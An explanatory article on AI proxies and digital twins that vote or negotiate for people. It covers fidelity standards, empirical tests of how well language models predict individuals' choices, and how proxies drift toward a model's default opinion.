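# AI agents that vote or negotiate for many people

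## What an AI proxy does in a group decision

An AI proxy is an AI agent that takes part in a group decision in place of a person or organisation. It can vote, bargain over terms or argue a position in a discussion. Most recent designs use a large language model, a program that learns to read and write ordinary language from large amounts of text. Research on proxies draws on social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences turn into collective decisions, and on older work on software agents that trade and negotiate for their owners. Proposed uses include national legislation, shareholder meetings and organisations that govern themselves on a blockchain. With proxies, as with every other way of combining preferences, some people may have no effect on the outcome.

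One small example is a housing association whose 100 members set a budget for repairs and improvements each spring. Most of them don't attend the meeting, but this year each member has an AI proxy that votes on the budget. Each member is a *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts, and each *proxy* has exactly one principal. The *decision mechanism* is the procedure that turns what the proxies do into a single budget, such as a rule that funds every item with more than fifty votes. After the budget passes, the association uses another AI agent to negotiate with roofing firms for the whole building. Some members want the cheapest roof and others want the builders gone by July. This agent is a *pooled agent* because it has to weigh its principals' wishes against each other. A proxy doesn't have to do this, since it can argue for one member while the mechanism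 combines the votes.

In ordinary proxy voting, as *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (2016) defines it, voters who cannot or do not want to vote transfer their voting rights to another person. That person has their own opinions. In the paper's model, each absent voter follows the active voter whose position is nearest, and active voters are weighted by how many followers they have. If sixty of the association's hundred members gave up their votes in this way, the opinions of the other forty would decide the budget. With an AI proxy for each member, the decision could in principle take all hundred members' opinions into account.

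### One vote from start to finish

Before a proxy can vote for Ines, who lives on the fourth floor and has a bad knee, it needs information about what she wants. Designers have proposed different ways to get it. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform on which the agent interviews its user, keeps a running text file of what it learns, and writes a fresh opinion from that file for each topic. César Hidalgo's *Augmented Democracy* separates active data, such as questionnaires and the user's own corrections, from passive data, such as reading habits and purchases. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports a test in Brazil that used volunteers' choices between random pairs of policies from a list of 67.

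None of these is a neutral measurement. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, give the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent leans towards the ban when asked how worried they are about children's mental health online, and against it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers may do online. They report no measurements, but the effect would not surprise survey researchers. Ines, too, may sound keen on a new lift if the interview starts with her knee and doubtful if it starts with the service charge.

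When the ballot opens, the proxy can fill in the items covered by its notes on Ines without asking her. For the rest, it has to guess, abstain or ask. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) recommends asking, and suggests that each owner set how often, because people differ in how many wrong guesses they will tolerate. Lavi's *One Person, One Bot* (2025) similarly lets each citizen decide how much freedom the agent has and when to step in personally.

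Next the mechanism combines the ballots. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes this step mathematically. Each participant *i* has a type θᵢ, which represents their preferences over the possible outcomes. A *social choice function* h assigns an outcome to every complete list of types. For example, it maps the preferences of all 100 members to a budget. Because nobody can observe types directly, a mechanism works from participants' actions. At each step, it takes the current state of the process and everyone's actions and produces the next state. The final state is the decision. The mechanism implements the social choice function if this decision is the outcome h assigns to the participants' types.

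Ines's proxy turns her wishes into a ballot, and the rule then turns a hundred ballots into a budget. Either step can go wrong even if the other works perfectly.

Afterwards Ines can look at what the proxy did and change it. A *correction* is a principal's change to what the proxy has recorded about them or done in their name. If Ines deletes a mistaken note that she cycles, next year's ballot will be better, but to improve this year's she has to withdraw the vote for a bicycle store before the count. A correction made after the count can't affect the current budget unless the association agrees to vote again.

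*Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (Grandi, 2018) includes a short story about a citizen named Sylvia, whose "voting avatar" has trained for years on her emails, her conversations and the votes she casts herself every month. One evening she finds that it has proposed a vote against extra visas for refugees from the Mars colonies, because she had opened some dubious web pages out of curiosity. She discusses it with the avatar for five minutes and comes away with a firmer view of immigration. For another vote, she gets a summary of reasons, a list of her earlier decisions on related issues, and a yellow warning that the proposed vote conflicts with her past arguments. She ignores the warning. The story doesn't address how many people would check their avatar's proposals as carefully as Sylvia does.

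### Mediators and simulations

Some AI systems that people sometimes call "representatives" are *mediators*, which help the people who are present. The Habermas Machine, for example, is a language-model system that collects written opinions from a group, drafts a statement the group might agree on, gathers criticism and revises the draft. Jarrett and colleagues took their data from sessions of this kind, with three to five people in each. The online platform Polis works on a larger scale. Participants submit statements of under 140 characters, others vote to agree, disagree or pass, and the software maps the clusters of opinion. Low and colleagues point out that participants in both systems still have to read, write and come back. A mediator might make the housing association's meeting much better, but only for the people who attend.

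A *simulation* of a population doesn't require anyone to attend. A planner could have a language model play 100 invented residents and poll them about the lift. Low and Duys mention start-ups, including Simile and Aaru, that build such "digital twins" of individuals and whole populations to predict behaviour. The predictions may well be accurate, but the simulation is accountable only to the planner who commissioned it. A real resident whose twin has the wrong opinion has no way to find out or correct it.

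The same model could serve as a proxy or a simulation, so the difference must lie in how it is used. A proxy has an identifiable principal, its actions count in the decision, and the principal can inspect and correct it. Some systems meet only some of these conditions. Jarrett and colleagues trained models to write as particular individuals would, which is close to what a proxy must do, but Low and colleagues still group the work with simulations because the individuals had no continuing say over their stand-ins. On Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, each agent has a person behind it, but nothing ties what the agent posts to what that person thinks. Hidalgo's proposal lets users correct their twins, but he wanted the first systems to be unofficial experiments whose votes would not count.

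### Ballots, rules and the lack of a deal

A proxy must express its principal's wishes in whatever form the mechanism accepts. On an *approval ballot*, the voter marks every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. A *ranking* orders the options from best to worst, which carries more information but needs a further rule to pick a winner. Under *majority rule*, an option passes if more than half of the voters support it.

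The form in which proxies report preferences can change the outcome, even when every proxy is perfect and the members' preferences stay the same. Suppose the association can afford one project. Forty members prefer a new façade, then the lift, then a playground. Thirty-five prefer the playground, then the lift, then the façade. The other twenty-five prefer the lift, then the playground, then the façade. If each proxy names only its principal's favourite, the façade leads with forty votes, although sixty members like it least. If each proxy submits a full ranking and the projects are compared in pairs, the lift beats the façade by 60 to 40 and the playground by 65 to 35. If each proxy approves its principal's top two, the lift wins with 100 approvals.

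Bargaining also has a *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if the negotiation ends without a deal. If last year's budget carries over when the proxies fail to agree on a new one by the end of March, members who liked last year's budget have less to lose by refusing offers than Ines does.

### Losing a vote and being silenced

Somebody loses in any vote on a contested question, so a loss alone doesn't show that the procedure is faulty. To find the people a procedure leaves out, it helps to ask how the outcome would have changed if they had wanted something else. The *influence* of a person or group is how much the outcome changes when their preferences change. A group is *silenced* when no change in its members' preferences would change any outcome in a series of decisions.

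Let F be the function that takes people's wishes, passes them through the proxies and the decision rule, and returns the outcome. Let *a* be what the group wants and *b* what everyone else wants. The group has influence on a decision if F(*a′*, *b*) differs from F(*a*, *b*) for some alternative *a′*. It is silenced if it has no influence on any decision in the run.

Suppose an association of 100 members decides a series of yes-or-no items by majority, and thirty of the members live on the upper floors. All thirty want a lift, but the other seventy split 15 for and 55 against, so the proposal loses by 45 to 55. On the bicycle store, the seventy split 35 to 35, so the upper floors decide the result. They therefore have influence, even though they lost the vote on the lift. If the seventy always voted alike, they would win every item whatever the upper floors wanted, and the upper floors would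 be silenced. The upper floors may still get things they like, such as a roof repair that all 100 members want, but the repair would have passed without their votes.

The definition refers to a series of decisions because a single yes-or-no vote cannot distinguish these cases. The losing side in such a vote has already cast all its votes for its option, so it could not have reversed the result by changing them.

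Members can also be silenced before the ballots are counted. Suppose the proxies of the thirty upper-floor members submit the same stock ballot whatever those members tell them. The record will show 100 per cent turnout, but nothing those thirty people want can change the budget, even if the voting rule is fair.

The test has to be applied to groups, because a single person's vote almost never changes the result. With 100 votes and a majority needed to pass, one member decides the result only if the other 99 split exactly 50 for and 49 against. If each of them tossed a fair coin, that would happen about 8 times in 100. With 10,000 voters the figure drops to about 0.8 in 100, and if opinion leans even 55 to 45 it is practically zero. Grandi connects this to the paradox of voting in political economy, in which the effort of casting one vote outweighs the expected benefit of affecting the result.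 He suggests it may explain why only 8 per cent of eligible voters took part when Madrid held an online vote on the renovation of a major square. A proxy reduces the effort of voting but doesn't make one vote more likely to decide the result.

So the test has to apply to people who share a wish or a circumstance, such as tenants or everyone above the third floor. The answer will depend on the rest of the electorate as well as the group, which is why thirty people could decide votes in one building and have no influence in the next. AI Frontiers expresses the hope that proxies could make minority votes matter more, because less affluent and less motivated groups vote less often and equal access to proxies would lower the barrier. This seems right for people whose only problem is absence. It does not help the upper floors in the association where the other seventy always agree, because all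 thirty can vote every time and still change nothing.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of software that takes part in politics for a person predates language models by many years. In *Democracy in Open Agent Systems* (2003), McBurney and Parsons observed that agents in an open computer system may represent people with conflicting goals, and asked which theory of democracy should govern the agents. Cabri, Ferrari and Leonardi's *A role-based mobile-agent approach to support e-democracy* (2005) gave developers a way to build e-democracy applications from mobile software agents. In *Intelligent Citizenship Assistants for Distributed Governance* (2007), Gimenez-Lugo, Tacla and Hubner wanted assistants that would also help citizens monitor what their representatives had decided. Hidalgo's version, "augmented democracy", would give every citizen a digital twin that predicts how they would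 vote on each bill. He dates the idea to a conversation in Santiago de Chile on 11 January 2018. (Lavi credits the 2018 proposal to Gudiño, but Gudiño-Rosero credits Hidalgo.) Grandi proposed voting avatars in June of that year, noting that people were already getting used to electronic commerce agents that spend money for them. Hidalgo conceded that the technology could not yet produce competent twins. Language models removed much of that obstacle because, as Gudiño-Rosero explains, they can process ordinary language, combine different kinds of information and hold a conversation. A proxy can now interview the person it represents, read a budget proposal and write a reasoned opinion on it, though that person may not share the opinion.

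## When a proxy represents its principal faithfully

A proxy's *fidelity* is how closely the result of its participation matches the result if its principal had taken part. This definition doesn't specify how the principal would have taken part. Ines, for example, might have voted one way if she had filled in a ballot at home and another way if she had gone to the meeting and listened to the arguments first.

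### Wishes, interests and changes of mind

Political theorists have long argued over the same problem with human representatives. Under the *delegate* model, representatives do what their constituents have told them to do, even if they think the constituents are wrong. Under the *trustee* model, they use their own judgement about what is good for the constituents. Edmund Burke gave the best-known defence of trusteeship in a 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol, who had elected him to the British Parliament. He told them that he owed them his judgement as well as his work. He objected that binding instructions would settle a question before Parliament had discussed it and leave the decision to people who might be three hundred miles from the debate.

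Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), thought that neither model was enough alone. On her account, representatives act in the interest of the people they represent and stay responsive to them. The two sometimes conflict, and representatives who then go against their constituents' wishes owe them a good explanation.

Suppose Ines tells her proxy that she opposes spending money on the façade. At the meeting, an engineer shows photographs of loose tiles above the front door, and Ines would have changed her mind if she had seen them. A delegate proxy votes against the repair, as instructed. A trustee proxy votes for it, because loose tiles are dangerous. That happens to be how Ines would have voted, but the trustee would have voted for the repair even if she had seen the photographs and decided to risk another year.

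A proxy could instead try to predict how Ines herself would react to the photographs. This seems closest to what she would want, but is the hardest to check. She can compare a delegate's vote with her instructions, and she can argue with a trustee about her interests. If the proxy tells her that the engineer would have convinced her, she may not know whether that is true. The simplest solution is to send her the photographs before the count. If there is no time, Ines will at least recognise a delegate's vote. Whether the proxy may depart from her instructions depends on what she has authorised.

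### Three standards for a faithful copy

Jarrett and colleagues compare what a proxy does during the process with what the person would have done. In their notation, the state *x* contains everything that has happened so far, including any draft or argument the participants have seen. A *policy* π(u|x) gives the probability of each response *u* in each state. They write π\* for the participants' real policies and π̃ for the policies after proxies have replaced some participants.

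A policy covers every state, so it includes how Ines would respond to the engineer. A delegate that votes the same way whatever happens at the meeting is therefore a bad copy of her, unless debate never changes her mind. But the payoffs in the model depend on a fixed type θᵢ, and the mathematics doesn't settle whether to score the result by what Ines wanted before the debate or after it.

The most obvious standard is *same behaviour*, which requires π̃(u|x) = π\*(u|x) for every state and every response. Jarrett and colleagues argue that this is both too strong and too weak. It is too strong because much of what people write makes no difference to the decision. Suppose each response splits into a relevant part u∥ and an irrelevant part u⊥. Ines might write "lift please!!" where her proxy writes "I support the lift". If the mechanism only registers support, the proxy should not fail for this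 difference in wording. Matching the relevant part would be enough, but there is seldom an obvious way to separate the two in advance.

The standard is too weak when the copy is imperfect, as any real copy will be. A small average error in single responses doesn't guarantee a small error in the final result, because each response changes what everyone reacts to next. If Ines's proxy leaves out her sentence about building noise, the draft agreement may not mention noise. Then nobody will comment on it, and the final text will have nothing about working hours.

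A different standard, *same step*, compares effects. Let Q(x, u) be a score for a state and the responses in it. For a mechanism τ, the expected score one step later is

(B_{π,τ} Q)(x, u) = E_{x′ ∼ τ(·|x,u)} E_{u′ ∼ π(·|x′)} Q(x′, u′).

The mechanism produces a new state x′, the participants respond with u′, and the formula averages the score over all possible outcomes. The proxies meet the standard if π̃ and π\* give the same average for every mechanism in a set 𝒯 and every score in a set 𝒬.

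*Same payoff* uses only the payoffs that participants get from the final decision. It applies the operator B to these payoffs once for each of the T steps, working backwards, to get the expected payoff at the beginning. The proxies pass if this expected payoff is the same with them as with the people.

These standards become progressively easier to meet. If Π(π\*) is the set of policies with the same behaviour, Π(π\*, 𝒯, 𝒬) the set with the same steps and Πᵀ(π\*, 𝒯, 𝒬) the set with the same payoffs, then

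Π(π\*) ⊆ Π(π\*, 𝒯, 𝒬) ⊆ Πᵀ(π\*, 𝒯, 𝒬).

Policies with identical responses give identical averages one step later. If two policies give identical one-step averages for every score in 𝒬, and those averages are also scores in 𝒬, then repeating the argument T times shows that their payoffs are identical.

The reverse doesn't hold. Jarrett and colleagues prove this with a copy that always has the right content but uses one fixed style. If the mechanism ignores style, no payoff changes, so the copy meets *same payoff*. But suppose a score equals 1 when a response is in any other style and 0 otherwise. Real participants vary their style, so their average is above zero. The copy's average is zero, so it fails *same step*. If 𝒯 and 𝒬 include every conceivable mechanism and score, *same step* is as strict as *same behaviour*.

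Jarrett and colleagues therefore base their measure on payoffs:

Representativity(π\*, π̃) = max over τ ∈ 𝒯 and Q ∈ 𝒬 of L( E_{ω ∼ f(π\*,τ)} Q(ω), E_{ω ∼ f(π̃,τ)} Q(ω) ).

Here ω is the final decision, f(π, τ) is the distribution of decisions that the policies and the mechanism produce together, and L measures the difference between the two expected payoffs. The name is a little confusing because a higher value means worse representation and zero is perfect. The maximum occurs at the mechanism and payoff for which the proxies do worst.

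The choice of mechanisms matters a great deal for people with no influence, such as the thirty upper-floor members whose seventy neighbours always vote alike. If 𝒯 contains only majority rule, the thirty members' proxies could submit blank ballots and still get a perfect score of zero, because nothing they submit affects the outcome. Adding a mechanism in which thirty votes can change the outcome would reveal the error. A good score on outcomes alone can mean either that a proxy is accurate or that its principal has no influence, so it is worth checking the ballots too.

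### Replacing critiques in a British debate

Jarrett and colleagues tried this on 1,662 written debates about British politics, with 2,290 participants in small groups. The debates covered questions such as whether to tax wealth above £10 million. Each followed the Habermas Machine's cycle, in which participants give their opinions, the mediator writes a draft, participants critique it and the mediator revises it. Participants didn't see each other's opinions or critiques.

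The researchers replaced only the critiques. For each participant, a language model received the question, the opinion the person had written, the draft statement, and the person's opinions and critiques from other debates. The researchers *fine-tuned* two models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, which means they trained existing models further on examples of this task. The examples came from 1,828 people. The researchers used the data from the other 462 people, and the questions those people had debated, only for testing.

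Models predicted a person's real critiques much better from that person's earlier writings than from a demographic profile. Adding the profile to the writings made almost no difference.

To measure fidelity, the researchers first calculated the probability each model gave to the real critique, and had a larger language model judge the simulated critiques against the real ones. They then ran the mediator again with simulated critiques, and used a separate payoff model to estimate how strongly each participant would agree with the new group statement and with the original. The average difference between these estimates is a practical version of the representativity measure that uses one mechanism and one payoff function instead of the worst case over many.

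Fine-tuned models did better on both levels, and the larger one did best. Estimated payoffs fell little or not at all when these models supplied one or all of the critiques, but fell significantly when models without fine-tuning did. In one example, a participant supported the wealth tax but warned that a severe tax would drive rich people abroad. The fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model produced a critique with the same warning. The fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model produced a critique that simply agreed with the draft and praised its nuance, omitting the participant's only reservation.

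Replacing one participant with a proxy had less effect than replacing the whole group, as one would expect. In the larger model's judgements of the final statements, the worst proxies fell 13 per cent short of the ceiling when they replaced one participant and 30 per cent short when they replaced everyone. Jarrett and colleagues suggest that a single replacement also had little effect because the mediator, as they had observed, disregards outlier critiques. This is the blank-ballot problem in a real system, since a proxy can get a participant's unusual objection wrong and still look faithful if the objection would have had little effect on the statement anyway.

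The experiment is encouraging, but it tests only part of a proxy's job. The participants had already written their own opinions on the question, which must have made their critiques easier to predict. A model estimated the payoffs, and nobody asked the participants whether they would have accepted the simulated critiques as their own. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement is the strongest test of a representative. They trained the models to simulate decision procedures, and say they don't advocate using the models to replace people's accountability for decisions.

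### Predicting the choices of Brazilian voters

The Brazilian test required much less writing. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) used data from Brazucracia, a website where 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies during the 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro.

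The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants. Each example listed a person's characteristics, such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation, along with a pair of policies and the person's choice. Every pair appeared in both orders, because language models often favour an option for its position. The models then predicted the other half's choices from their demographic descriptions.

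Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, predicted 76.7 per cent of these choices correctly. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 70.4 per cent, and Mistral and Falcon were just behind. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. These are all old models, and newer ones might do better, but they would still make the same prediction for two people of the same age, sex, education, town and politics, even if one of them had spent years campaigning against the policy in question. A proxy should know its principal, but these figures only measure how well a model can guess a stranger's views.

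Gudiño and colleagues compared the models with a "bundle rule", which predicts that left-wing participants always choose Lula's policies and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models were more accurate than this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing participants chose one of Lula's policies, for example, the rule was right 71 per cent of the time and every model was right at least 80 per cent of the time. The models also predicted choices between two policies from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction, with 65 to 77 per cent accuracy.

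All three cases in which a model lost to the rule involved left-wing participants who chose one of Bolsonaro's policies. These cases are a small part of the results, but they are where a personal proxy would be most useful, because someone who always agrees with a party can already vote for it. All six models also predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives or centrists, and people with a college education more accurately than people without one, even after the researchers balanced the training samples.

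#### Adding predicted votes

The study also tested whether predicted choices could improve an estimate of what all 267 participants wanted. For each policy *i*, let wᵢⱼ be the number of times participants chose it over policy *j*. Its *win rate* is

Wᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ / Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ),

or the share of its comparisons that it won. The researchers calculated the win rates from a random sample of participants and compared them with the win rates from everyone, using R², which is 100 per cent if the two agree perfectly.

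With a sample of 5 per cent of the participants, about 13 people, R² was about 30 per cent. It rose to about 75 per cent when the researchers added the model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants. With a sample of 25 per cent, the predictions raised R² by 7 to 10 percentage points, and with samples above about 30 per cent they helped little. The improvement was larger when the model also learned from some of the choices made by the people it was predicting, which suggests that a person's own choices carry information that their demographics don't.

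Better totals would help a planner who can afford to survey only a few people, but it is less clear that they help the people whose votes the model filled in. The model predicts those votes from each person's age, education and politics, and from the choices of people in the sample. If everyone outside the sample had wanted the opposite, the model would have made the same predictions. By the test of influence, these people are silenced, although the estimate appears to include them.

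The thesis by Gudiño-Rosero extends the work to organisations as principals, using digital twins of Swiss political parties. Each twin combines AI agents based on individual lawmakers' votes, speeches and documents from 2003 to 2023. The agents discussed twelve proposals that went to popular votes between 2024 and 2026 and produced a party statement on each. These statements often covered more of the views within a party than its official communications did, mainly for left-wing and centrist parties. A party twin is harder to evaluate than a personal one because there is no single person whose answers it should match. Gudiño-Rosero also warns that outside inputs can change a digital twin's behaviour and, as a result, the collective outcome.

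### Right on average, wrong about the person

Suppose 60 of the association's 100 members want a new lift, and their proxies cast exactly 60 votes for it. If a model had instead estimated the total correctly but assigned the votes at random, only about 52 members would have had the vote they wanted. The lift would pass either way, but the difference matters when members change their minds. If thirty supporters turned against the lift, the model would still assign it 60 votes, and those members would have no influence on the result.

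Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, show that digital twins of real people can roughly match an average effect without predicting how individuals differ. They used the ready-made twins from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset with more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans, and looked at 12 behavioural experiments that each compared answers under two conditions. In an experiment on framing, the change of condition shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94, a reasonable match. But the correlation between people's deviations from the average for their condition and their twins' deviations was 0.003, so the twins contained practically no information about who would differ from the average.

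The framing result was typical. The median correlation across the twelve experiments was 0.028, and ten were below 0.10. The highest, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong. Twins can therefore be informative about individuals but wrong about the group, or the reverse.

Wang and colleagues also give a formula for how much such twins can help a survey. If *n* people answer a question themselves, twins answer for *N* others, and the correlation between people and their twins is ρ, the variance of the estimated average can fall by at most ρ²/(1 + n/N). With a correlation of 0.2, the reduction is at most 4 per cent, however many twins are added. A survey of 100 people would then be about as precise as one of 104 without twins. The Brazilian gains were much bigger, probably because 13 people's choices spread over 67 policies give only about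 a dozen comparisons for each policy. With so little data, even a rough idea of which policies are popular helps a lot.

#### What accuracy scores hide

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on the same population. They invited participants from the dataset to join 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and asked the twins the same questions. To measure accuracy, they divided the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.83.

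The twins' accuracy averaged 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. The same model scored 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts. The latter score is not significantly different from the full twin's, so the rest of the 500 answers added almost nothing to accuracy.

Twins built from people's full data correlated better with them than twins built from demographics alone (0.197 versus 0.145). Peng and colleagues show how correlation can improve without a smaller average error, using the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic model might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. The average error is one point in each case, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. Whether this improves a vote depends on where the line between yes and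 no falls. Correlations were lower on political questions, which counts against using twins to vote.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality questionnaires. Many models had a low average error because they stayed close to the typical answer. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though a limited one.

The most favourable results come from the revised version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which uses the much newer Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked for about two hours each to 1,052 American adults, who also completed surveys and repeated them two weeks later. The researchers then had the model predict each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, while withholding that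 person's answer to the question being predicted.

| Source of the predicted answer | Share matching the person's answer |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model with demographics | 60.4% |
| Model with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model with interview | 69.4% |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

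As the last row shows, people don't always agree with themselves, and it would be unfair to expect 100 per cent from a proxy when its principal matches their own answers only 79.5 per cent of the time. Some studies therefore divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. The best twin here would then score 92 per cent, but always choosing the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the person, would score 75. It is more informative to say that the best twin covered about two thirds of the distance between the accuracy of the most common answer and the person's own consistency.

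Park and colleagues also checked whether the twins resembled their own principals more than a generic simulation. Twins given only demographics matched the answers of a generic model given no information about the person 75 per cent of the time, and matched the person's answers only 61 per cent of the time. Twins given interviews and surveys matched the generic model 64 per cent of the time and the person 73 per cent of the time. The errors of a poorly informed proxy thus tend towards the model's default answers, but better information about the principal can mostly prevent this.

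These twins may have done better than those of Peng and colleagues because the model is newer and the interviews add information. The test was also easier in one respect, because survey answers are good at predicting other survey answers, and the new studies of Peng and colleagues were less similar to the questions that participants had already answered. In five economic games with real money at stake, the twins of Park and colleagues predicted people's choices no more accurately than a model that predicted the average choice for everyone. A vote on a service charge has something in common with both a survey question and a game about money, so it isn't clear which result applies to the association.

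These tests mostly compare a twin with answers people give without discussion, so they are better evidence about a delegate proxy than about one that must predict what Ines would think after hearing the engineer. The British critiques come closer to testing the second kind, since participants responded to a new text, but they could not hear each other's arguments.

#### Who gets a worse proxy

An average accuracy of 73 per cent could also hide large differences between members. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views, which broadly fits the Brazilian results on education. If an association's proxies had the same bias, they would vote against the wishes of less educated members more often than against those of other members.

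More information about each person seems to reduce this problem. When Park and colleagues built digital twins from demographics, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted political groups was 7.9 percentage points. With interviews and surveys, it was 5.2 points, no larger than the gap in how consistently those groups answered the questions themselves. The gap by education fell from 6.9 to 2.7 points, although the gap by religious attendance grew slightly.

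A two-hour interview is a lot to ask of members who don't have time for the annual meeting. But when Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 per cent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. The remaining fifth could include remarks that people only make once they have warmed up, so a short interview might do worse, but twenty-five minutes could probably still produce a much better proxy than demographics alone.

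## How proxies drift toward the model's default opinion

A proxy will often have to vote on something its principal never mentioned. Ines's notes may cover the lift and the service charge but not solar panels. If her proxy votes on them anyway, its answer will come mostly from what the language model learned in training. A model's *default opinion* on a question is the view it expresses when it knows nothing about the principal.

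*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) includes a simple way to measure this drift. The researchers simulate a person's vote by giving a model the person's biography and a policy proposal. To get the default, they leave out the biography and ask whether the model would support the proposal and whether such a policy would benefit society as a whole. Peng and colleagues instead used the model's answers to their survey questions when it had no information about the person. The two methods may give different results, since a model could say it supports a carbon tax but predict that a typical voter opposes it. A proxy that lacks information about its voter might fall back on either answer.

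The digital twins' answers in that study were closer to the uninformed model's than to their principals', even though the twins had many of their principals' answers to work from. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance was 0.175 to the uninformed model and 0.252 to the person. This comparison slightly understates the twins' accuracy, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, the twins' answers showed more willingness to pay taxes for better healthcare, more acceptance of hiring algorithms and less concern about targeted advertising than their principals' answers did.

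### Equal influence, unequal errors

Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, describe this drift with a formula. On average, a proxy reports

λθ + (1 − λ)μ,

where θ is the principal's preference, μ is the default and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The more the principal reveals, the larger λ becomes. A proxy that knows nothing reports μ, and one that knows everything reports θ.

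Suppose the housing association sets a monthly payment into a repair fund by averaging the amounts its 100 members want to pay. The model's default is €50. Eighty members want to pay €55 and twenty want €10, and all have told their proxies enough for λ to be 0.6.

| | Eighty members | Twenty members | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred payment | €55 | €10 | €46 |
| Proxy's report | €53 | €26 | €47.60 |
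| Error | €2 | €16 | €1.60 |

Each member of either group has the same influence, 40 per cent less than they would have with perfect proxies. If any one member decides to pay €10 less, the proxy's report falls by €6 and the average falls by 6 cents instead of 10. But the error in each report is (1 − λ) times the distance between the principal's preference and the default, so it is eight times as large for the twenty members as for the eighty. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) uses the term "representation disparity" for cases like this, where a model is reasonably accurate overall but reproduces some groups' preferences less accurately.

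Adding more members doesn't fix the problem. If the proxies' errors were random, many would cancel out in the average. But here the proxies report too high a figure for everyone below €50, and proxies that use the same model share the same default.

When the question is yes or no, the drift can reverse a member's vote. Suppose the association votes on whether the payment should be at least €20. The twenty members would vote no, but their proxies would report a preference of €26 and vote yes. A proxy would report €20 even for a member who wants to pay nothing, so all 100 proxies would vote yes whatever the members wanted.

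Equal influence also depends on everyone having the same λ. Digital twins tend to be less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, so λ may well be lower for them. If λ were 0.4 for the twenty members, their proxies would report €34, and each would have a third less influence than a member of the larger group.

### Paying to be heard

Principals can raise λ by telling their proxies more, but this takes time and may cost them some privacy. Chen, Huang and Luo model the choice as a game between two people, Alice and Bob. Each chooses how much to reveal, α, from 0 to 1. The weight λ(α) rises with diminishing returns, and the cost c(α) rises faster and faster until it becomes infinite at α = 1. The team decision θ_T is the average of the two proxies' reports. Each person wants to minimise

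L = (θ − θ_T)² + c(α),

which is the squared distance between their preference and the decision, plus the cost of revealing information.

Let d = θ − μ be a person's distance from the default. The *trigger price* p = c′(0)/λ′(0) is the cost of revealing the first bit of information divided by how much it improves the report. If Bob reveals nothing, Alice reveals something only when her d² is greater than p. People close to the default reveal nothing because an uninformed proxy already reports something close to what they want.

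For their simulations, Chen, Huang and Luo set λ(α) = α and c(α) = −ln(1 − α), which makes the trigger price 1. If Alice is three units above the default, their equations give the following *equilibria*, in which neither person could do better by changing only their own choice. Decisions are measured as distances from the default.

| Bob's preference | Alice reveals | Bob reveals | Decision by proxies | Decision in person |
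|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit above | 0.81 | 0 | 1.22 | 2 |
| 3 units above | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 units below | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |

When Bob wants the same decision as Alice, both free-ride by holding back, because each benefits from what the other reveals. The decision ends up a whole unit short of the one they both want. When Bob wants the opposite, both reveal more, since anything Bob tells his proxy pulls the decision away from what Alice wants. Each loses about 2.2 by revealing information, yet the decision lands on the default, where it would have been if both had said nothing. Neither can stop alone without the decision moving towards what the other wants.

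Bob does best when he is one unit above the default. He reveals nothing, and because Alice's proxy understates her preference, the decision is 0.22 units from what he wants. If they had both attended in person, it would have been one unit away. Proxies can never produce a smaller combined squared error than direct participation, which yields the true average and so minimises that error, but one person can still gain at the other's expense.

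Whether proxies are worth using depends on the cost of taking part in person. If this is C for each person, the total loss with proxies is no larger than without them when C is at least

[(1 − λ_A)d_A + (1 − λ_B)d_B]²/4 + (c_A + c_B)/2.

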